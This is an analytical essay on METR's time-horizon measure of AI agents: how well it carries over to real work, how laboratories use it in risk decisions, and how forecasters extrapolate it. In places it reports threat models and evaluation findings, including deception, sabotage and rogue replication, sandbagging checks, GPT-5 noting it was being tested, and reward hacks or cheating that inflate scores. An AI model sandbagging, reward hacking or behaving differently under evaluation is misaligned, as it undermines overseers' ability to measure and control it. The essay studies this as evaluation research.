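One likely cause of the gap is how laboratories train their models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. More of this training could add many hours to a model's horizon on checkable tasks without making it much better at deciding which evaluation is worth building.

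## Judging whether a horizon carries over to real work

Models' weak results on judgment tasks suggest that a horizon measured on self-contained, automatically scored tasks overstates what they can do in ordinary work. Critics often claim both that horizons on real work are shorter than METR's and that they grow more slowly, but these claims have very different consequences. If horizons on some kind of work are ten times shorter but double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they trail METR's figures by about a year. If they take twice as long to double, the ratio between METR's horizons and theirs grows tenfold every two years, and METR's trend soon stops being a guide to that work.

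### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues looked for both effects in their own task suite. They listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it had.

A task gets a point, for example, if the agent can use up something it cannot replace, such as a limited number of queries to a checking program. It gets another if the environment changes while the agent does nothing, and another if the agent has no ready way to check its answer. It gets a point for the risk of an irreversible mistake if a fairly weak performer with a background in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently damaging the score in the first half of the work. A task with an unstated purpose gets a point only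 if the scoring would penalize an agent that met the written conditions but missed that purpose. An agent told to train a good small language model, for instance, might meet every written condition with a model that takes a minute to produce each token. Tasks also get points for opponents that exploit weak play and for requiring real-time coordination with others.

The average task in the suite scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which would make this normal part of a researcher's job messier than any task in the suite.

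Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. If a model would succeed half the time on a task of average messiness, it would succeed about 18% of the time on an equally long task with four more points. On the two curves given earlier for GPT-5, the messier task would have to be four to seven times shorter to bring the chance back to 50%. This conversion is rough and doesn't extend to the research paper, because at 15 points the same straight line would subtract 96 percentage points, which is more than most models' success rate to begin with.

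Kwa and colleagues warn that the effect may be exaggerated, because they chose the features partly with the weaknesses of current models in mind. For the same reason, the scores may predict the results of much later models poorly.

Their reading of failed runs gives some idea of those weaknesses in early 2025. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function using as few probes as possible. Agents also tended to assume that they knew how to do a task. When told that a file explained how to use a programming interface, they typically guessed how to use it and opened the file only after an error. They had become much less likely to fail by repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 but 2 of 32 by o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without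 checking it.

Models improved at least as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. This comparison is coarse, since a rise from 5% to 45% takes more improvement on METR's log-odds scale than a rise from 30% to 70%, but if anything it understates progress on the messier tasks.

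Witkin argues that the graph for the messier half should have been METR's main result, because no model on it succeeded more than 30% of the time. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate. His point supports the claim that models do worse on realistic tasks, but not the claim that they improve more slowly on them.

The larger problem is that even the messier tasks score at most 8, so comparing them with clean tasks can't show what happens between 9 and 15, where Kwa and colleagues place writing a research paper. They accept that the trend could be meaningfully slower on the work an AI would have to do to replace software engineers.

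### Other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR applied its method to other domains and reported that horizons there also grew exponentially, but from different levels. Mainly because of this finding, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

In video understanding, the time people needed for a task was only weakly related to the models' success. One likely reason is that a person needs an hour to watch an hour-long film, even though a question about it may depend on only ten seconds. The time then measures the film's length rather than the question's difficulty.

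A weak relationship between task length and success undermines the horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian use the term, a horizon applies to a particular population of tasks and works only if success falls steadily as tasks get longer. If the log-odds of success fall by just 0.1 with each doubling of length, a model whose success rate rises from 50% to 55% at a given length quadruples its horizon. If they fall by 0.6, which is typical of METR's tasks, the same improvement lengthens the horizon by only about a quarter.

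The definition also means that a model has no single horizon for real work. Reviewing contracts and repairing databases are different populations of tasks, and a model has a separate horizon on each, if it has one at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's cross-domain study and work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) on economically relevant tasks as substantive challenges to using time horizons outside software.

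### When people judge the result

Automatic scoring checks only what its tests cover, so a program may pass and still be badly organised, undocumented or awkward for the next person to change. METR found that agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring, in which a person judges the work as a whole, than under automatic scoring.

METR found the same problem with SWE-bench. Maintainers reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests, and many were not good enough to merge into the project, according to a note linked from METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

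A stricter standard can shorten a horizon considerably. Suppose that maintainers accept 70% of the solutions that pass the tests. A model must then pass 71% of the time for maintainers to accept half of its work, which on GPT-5's published curve would cut the horizon from 137 minutes to about 45. If they accepted only 50%, even a model that passed every test would have only half of its work accepted, and the 50% horizon would fall almost to zero. The doubling time would stay the same, however, if maintainers also accepted 70% of later models' passing solutions and the curves kept their slope.

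When maintainers at METR graded the models' repairs to METR's own code, no model scored above zero on three of the six tasks. On another task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five attempts. Different maintainers gave similar scores, with correlations of 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. People who know the project can therefore grade such work consistently.

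A horizon also doesn't include the time people spend reviewing an agent's work. METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to score one attempt. If they could have made the repair themselves in five minutes, an agent would have to succeed on at least 70% of attempts to save them time. For the issue that took a maintainer 235 minutes, a success rate of 1.5% would be enough. A 50% horizon can therefore understate an agent's value on long tasks that are quick to check, and overstate it on short ones.

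METR published a note on the limitations of time horizons in January 2026. On its results page, METR also warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

### Trials with software developers

METR has also measured whether AI tools save people time. In a randomized trial, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down by 19%.

The trial measured how fast a person works with a model, including the time spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes, while the horizon measures what the model completes by itself. The result can therefore be consistent with the horizon of about an hour that METR was then reporting for the best models, although the two seem to conflict. The trial's developers were also experienced, and people who know a project work much faster than METR's contractors, so a task that looks short to such a developer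 may be well beyond a one-hour horizon.

METR's follow-up suggests that newer models do speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers the study's design reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The study therefore lost the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

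Many developers now also run several agents at once. Someone who supervises four agents for an hour may finish four tasks in that time, but a study that times each task separately would record an hour for each and miss most of the gain.

The two trials are good evidence that AI became more useful in real software work between early 2025 and early 2026. They don't provide a growth rate to compare with METR's trend, because the first result is a slowdown and the second is an uncertain speed-up from a biased selection of tasks.

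### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam bases his case against METR's chart on data from the laboratories. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its agents on internal research tasks of different lengths. Google published a similar chart when it announced its Argon model, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. Naam estimates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

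Naam compares these figures with an extrapolation of METR's chart. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so he can estimate a horizon that METR has not measured from a newer model's index score. He finds that the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

OpenAI's published percentages support his estimate of the level. The rough curve drawn earlier through its two success rates for October puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, which exactly matches Naam's adjusted figure. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation extends the curve far below two hours. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* (2026) similarly reports that in September, tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention more than half the time.

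The factors of 33 and 41 are less certain. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart, at 4 hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The rest of the gap comes from extrapolating to newer models.

The human times may not be comparable either. METR uses a newcomer's time, while OpenAI's estimates probably assume someone who knows the project, although the company's summary does not specify this. Naam acknowledges that the difference can be as much as tenfold but replies that the gaps are much larger. However, dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of only about 3 and 4. Dividing them by 5.5, the ratio of the contractor's time to the maintainer's on METR's 20-minute repair, leaves 6 and 7.5. Four additional points of messiness would shorten a horizon by about as much.

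OpenAI and METR also define success differently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's figure as the share of tasks completed without human intervention. Nobody can interrupt an agent on METR's tasks, but a researcher at OpenAI may step in because the plan has changed or a hint is quicker than waiting. The agent may then lose credit for a task it would have finished. The figure can also overstate success, since, according to TechRadar, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

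Even so, METR's hours can't be taken literally. If a laboratory manager wants to know how long a research task can be before an agent becomes unreliable, Naam's 16 minutes is a better first guess than METR's 4 hours. METR may still have measured its own tasks well, since newcomers' times and messier assignments could explain most of the difference.

Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. In an internal survey described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers could prefer even an agent that often fails if it is fast and they can quickly spot its mistakes.

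### Whether the gap is widening

If horizons on OpenAI's research tasks grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon make up even a hundredfold difference. His forecast of slower progress therefore depends on his other claim, that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

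Google's data can't help to settle this, because its chart covers only one period. The case rests on OpenAI, and there the answer depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The same two-point curves, fitted to OpenAI's figures for March and October, give these estimates:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
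| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | about 19 months |

At 50% success, growth is somewhat slower than METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. At 80%, it is far slower. The two rates differ because success improved proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve of success against task length shallower. The 80% estimates are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the data, but Naam also found slow growth at that level using fuller data.

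A slow-growing 80% horizon limits anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised, and it may have causes that better models cannot remove. Suppose that 10% of assigned tasks are impossible, for example because the request is contradictory or a tool is broken. An agent must then succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With October's slope, this cuts the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with such tasks, but it depends on how many there are, and he devotes an appendix to that uncertainty.

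Four months is also a short period, in which a horizon should slightly more than double at METR's rate. Changes in what researchers ask agents to do could hide an increase of that size or make one appear where there was none. Infobae reports that OpenAI itself warned that part of its agents' improvement may come from such changes.

The mix of tasks affects the overall success rate because agents do much better at some tasks than others. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data, gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. OpenAI's rates are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. If requests were split equally between those last two tasks, the overall rate would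 be 52%. If researchers moved to one monitoring task for every three coding tasks, it would fall to about 39%, although the agents had become no worse at either.

Success rates could rise faster than agents' ability if researchers learn which jobs suit agents and delegate more of those, or more slowly if researchers give better agents harder jobs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the researchers were assigning longer and more complex tasks. Comparing tasks of equal length removes only part of this bias, since one three-hour job can be much harder than another.

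Harder assignments are therefore a plausible reply to Naam, but nobody has measured how much of the slow growth they explain. METR's messiness scores, its holistic scoring and the laboratories' own data support the claim that horizons are shorter on real work. The claim that those horizons also grow more slowly depends mainly on one company's estimates over a few months, at one level of success. METR's finding of similar growth on its cleaner and messier tasks and in other domains counts against this second claim, but that finding comes mostly from models from before 2026 and tasks cleaner than real research.

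Giving each new model the same set of real research tasks, graded by the researchers who set them, would distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in the difficulty of their assignments. OpenAI could build such a set from work its staff have already delegated, if it kept the finished solutions out of its training data.

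## Using horizons in system cards and laboratory risk decisions

Laboratories have to judge whether a model is dangerous before anyone knows how well it does real research, so they rely on tests. In risk assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2025, the horizon has mostly been supporting evidence that a model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe. None of these assessments includes a horizon length that would trigger a safeguard or stop a release. METR came closest to setting one in November 2025, when it judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be too weak to pose the dangers it was considering.

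### GPT-5 and the argument from horizon to risk

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 for OpenAI, which released the model in August 2025. In the system card, OpenAI reports METR's estimate of the 50% horizon as about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. OpenAI lists METR's work last among seven evaluations of "AI self-improvement", a model's ability to help build better models, and ran the other six itself. In one, models had to diagnose 20 problems that had each held up a major project at the company for at least a day, and GPT-5 scored 2%.

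METR considered three ways GPT-5 might contribute to a catastrophe. It might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, deceive researchers about its abilities or sabotage further AI development, or achieve "rogue replication", acquiring and keeping the resources to run itself outside human control. METR tentatively judged all three unlikely. GPT-5's horizon was on the long-term trend, and METR thought abilities at this level were far from sufficient for any of the three.

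The system card doesn't give the horizon that any of these dangers would require, so readers can't check how far GPT-5 was from it. For deception, a horizon on software tasks is weak evidence anyway, because a model could mislead its evaluators in a single answer. METR therefore also examined GPT-5's written reasoning. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). But METR staff who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named METR's shuffled-embeddings task.

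A low horizon is reassuring only if the model was trying and METR ran it well. METR could not establish this for GPT-5 from outside, so it asked OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that the results were consistent with the growth in training compute, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve them. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

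METR expected its conclusions to hold through further development as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. The time horizon had grown by half between those two models, from 1.5 hours to 2.25 hours, so another increase of the same proportion would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that increase would take about four months.

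The margin mattered because METR tested the model so late. A dangerous model can cause harm before its public release if the laboratory uses it internally or someone steals it. METR acknowledged that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to take precautions would already have passed.

### Projecting six months ahead

In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The 50% horizon was 1.2 times GPT-5's, well within the margin METR had allowed in August.

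METR now defined its margin as six months of further development. The earlier definition was circular, because a model that improved by more than the permitted step would not have counted as an incremental improvement. METR also limited the assessment to the tenfold speed-up and rogue replication. It left out most forms of sabotage, because assessing them convincingly might require working much more closely with OpenAI.

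To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become, METR bootstrapped its data to get thousands of plausible pairs of values for the new model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models' horizons were growing, then projected future horizons from each pair. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, which adds two months of growth. For each future date, METR took the horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR believed that most other methods would give less than 20 hours.

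METR gave several reasons a 20-hour horizon would still be too short. Agents would probably fail more than half their attempts at longer jobs, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Their 80% horizon would be only about 5 hours. METR also expected agents to do worse in real settings than on its tasks, since earlier agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

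Speeding up researchers tenfold would require nearly full automation, because people have to check the work. METR estimated that in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time it would have taken to write it. If it takes 15%, even an agent that writes code instantly speeds up the work less than sevenfold. An agent attempting rogue replication would have to work reliably while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it.

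METR also tested whether it might have badly underestimated the model:

| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful reward hacks as successes | about 3 h 48 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Best result of any agent on each task | about 10 h |
| The same, without the faulty tasks | 15 h 35 min |

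The first four estimates are far below 20 hours. The last two describe an imaginary agent that does as well on each task as whichever agent did best on it, which METR used to find out how long a horizon its suite could measure. Both are also below 20 hours, so METR had not shown that the suite could detect a model at that level. METR had more direct evidence from two software projects that would each take a person over 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each.

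Within six months of this projection, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The projection concerned OpenAI's models and used the TH1 tasks, so this estimate does not refute it. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1, and if the projection's worst case for April 2026 grew in the same proportion, it would be about 21 hours. A safety limit in hours therefore needs to be tied to a named task suite, and METR would have to recalculate the limit whenever the suite changed.

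The argument also depended more on what OpenAI told METR than it had in August. OpenAI now assured METR that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and supplied confidential information to support the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR assumed that the assurances were true and did not verify them independently. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report, although METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

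### Assessments without a usable horizon

OpenAI's next major system card, for GPT-5.2, lists no METR evaluation under AI self-improvement. All the tests listed there are OpenAI's own. One checks whether a model can reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees, and others involve machine-learning competitions, replicating research papers, and problems that had delayed projects at the company.

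METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but its time-horizon estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR (2026) still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's abilities to safeguards. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

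Even the lowest estimate had an interval reaching 40 hours, twice the bound METR had used in November. If 20 hours had been a threshold, METR could not have cleared Sol on this measurement. The appeal to the trend is also weaker than it was for GPT-5, which METR measured in 2025 and found to be on trend. A trend alone can't rule out that a new model departs from it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other benchmark scores.

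METR has done less of this work for other American laboratories. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations up to September 2026. METR prepared 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR has also measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4, but a measurement does not mean that the company used the result in a risk decision. Google and Meta did join OpenAI and Anthropic in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

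### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover several models at once. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

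METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so every employee could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic counted this person as a no. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance if people chose the direction and agents did everything else.

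METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It cited its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR also listed its time horizons for Anthropic's models among the public evidence, noting that it had not collected them for this review but that they informed its impressions. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon reached 66 hours, so METR could not have judged the risk from the horizon alone, and public experience with the model was at least as important.

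Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was noticeably less sure, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### Hours of unattended work

Laboratories also advertise how long their models can run without help. In late 2025, Anthropic said that Claude had worked on its own for more than 30 hours and built an entire Slack-style workplace chat app, according to Luisa Rodriguez on a podcast from 80,000 Hours. A commenter in a forum thread started by tdko gives the METR horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new model that autumn, as 113 minutes.

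The two figures are compatible because a horizon is not a running time, a distinction that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* also makes. In addition, a chat app is partly a set of separate features that an agent can build one by one, whereas METR excludes tasks that are easy to split up.

A single successful project also doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. The 30-hour claim would still be true if the agent had failed at nine similar projects. The claim is useful publicity and some evidence that long projects are possible, but it can't support a conclusion about risk without the number of attempts, the time a human would need for the project and an independent check of the finished work.

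In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that METR's time horizons had been doubling roughly every four months and that, if this continued, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The arithmetic is sound, since going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to two working weeks (80 hours) would take 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months. But the trend is for 50% success on tasks like METR's, so it does not imply that a laboratory could hand over weeks of ordinary research to AI in early 2027.

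In the same post, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that a researcher's total output must have at least doubled if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He warned that others at METR disagreed with him. His assumption about the code is doubtful, since agents may write longer code than people for the same job.

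### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version

When Anthropic measures how fast its models improve, it uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than the horizon. To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score *p* on a benchmark depends on the model's ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a number *a* for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

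ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. The formula closely resembles METR's curve, but METR derives difficulty from how long tasks take people, while Epoch infers it from how well the models do. Epoch can therefore add a hard new benchmark without paying anyone to spend weeks on it. The disadvantage is that a point on the index does not correspond to any amount of work.

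Anthropic's version, the AECI, also covers its unreleased models. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models up to Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

The index can miss improvements in the work that matters most for risk. In the August risk report, Anthropic considered an internal system called Model 2 somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on the AECI, or about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates the improvement because Anthropic built the model for internal use and did not give it many general skills.

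### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of AI development at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, relied publicly on the AECI. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the study at length, they had data on training, compute and internal benchmark scores, and conducted about 15 interviews. The data included scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models between July and October.

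Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 times since October 2025 was higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it included newer models. From all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

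METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The public evidence for this cause is weaker than for the acceleration itself. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that exceeds the tenfold speed-up that METR had treated as dangerous in 2025, yet the company's progress had only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

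Causes other than AI assistance can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thought that such causes had probably played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025.

Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that when he allowed for the jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough calculation from Anthropic's figures gives a similar result. At 1.9 times the old rate, the index would rise by about 26 points in a year. Subtracting the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the trend leaves about 20 points, or 1.5 times the old rate.

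Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. Even if so, this does not answer Ord's objection to the public evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

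The public evidence suggests that progress has probably accelerated, since even on Ord's reading it is clearly faster than before. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the case that the acceleration was twofold and that AI caused most of it. The index, like the horizon, also covers tasks that are easy to grade.

### A threshold of two years' progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on the speed of progress. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned that, before reaching that point, it would make its models much harder to steal and would closely monitor its own AI development.

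In the August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR also reviewed a private version of the report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

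The published estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter. A company that waits until its best estimate passes 2 has about an even chance of acting too late. To be reasonably sure of having its safeguards ready in time, it would have to act when the upper end of the interval reached 2, well before the best estimate did.

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and Anthropic's own policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic later conceded this in a filing for its stock market listing, citing its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It announced no new safeguards in the filing and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

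## Using horizons to forecast dates

Many forecasters extend METR's trend to estimate when AI will have abilities that no model has yet. Such a forecast needs four inputs: the horizon of the best current model, the horizon that the ability would require, the current doubling time, and a rule for how it will change.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate when a model will have a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The forecaster could start from METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The target is 125 times as long, or just under seven doublings. Seven doublings take about 25 months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, and 49 months at METR's original rate of seven months per doubling. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the bound, a model would reach the target in June 2028 at the faster rate or June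 2030 at the slower one.

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the seventh takes only 1.9 months and all seven take about 19, which brings the date forward to December 2027. The same calculation for other targets gives these waiting times, in months:

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time |
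|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 | 11 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 49 | 19 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 31 | 60 | 21 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 37 | 72 | 24 |

Errors in the starting horizon affect the forecast date less. ErnestScribbler considered a shared error of a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Requiring higher reliability makes the date later. METR put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so a model that succeeds at 80% of year-long tasks is 9.3 doublings away, or 34 months at the fast rate.

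In its first extrapolation, METR expected models to reach a one-month time horizon in about 2030, provided that its results generalised to real software tasks. With the faster doubling time, the table puts the same target in spring 2027. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers ignored METR's condition and took the study to predict AI capable of replacing most workers within five years.

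### Why shrinking doublings reach infinity

If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* = *d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

When *r* is below 1, *r*ⁿ approaches zero as *n* grows, so *T* cannot exceed *d*/(1 − *r*). For a first doubling of 3.6 months and an *r* of 0.9, the limit is 36 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in May 2029.

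An AI that could do every task human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, so the idea is less absurd than it sounds. Successive doublings might also take less time, on the intuition that someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, whereas moving from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires new skills such as planning. But neither argument implies that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or that doublings have already begun to speed up.

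METR's past data provide a rough check on the 10% rule, under which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The horizon doubled 14.8 times between GPT-2's two seconds and 16 hours, which would have taken more than 11 years under the rule but actually took about seven. A reduction of about 5.5% per doubling would fit those two endpoints, and would put the 2,000-hour horizon 21 months away and the infinite one about five and a half years away. However, two endpoints can't establish that doubling times have been shrinking at all, and a single speed-up in 2024 would also fit them.

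Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, he argues, one cannot say that AI is improving exponentially or speeding up. A forecaster can still extrapolate the horizon as a number, but doubling it from one minute to two may not represent the same improvement in ability as doubling it from one year to two. A long run of regular doublings at short task lengths is therefore weak evidence about the pace at long ones.

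### AI 2027 and its curve

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, founded this small forecasting group, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario, as another co-author summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

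The timelines model behind the scenario followed the steps above. It started from METR's horizons, estimated how long a horizon a "superhuman coder" would need, and simulated many paths between the two. On some paths the doubling time stayed constant, and on others each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In the model, AI also sped up AI research before fully automating programming, which shortened the later doublings further.

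Even the people who worked on the model disagreed about the result. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected the wait for superhuman coders to be about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

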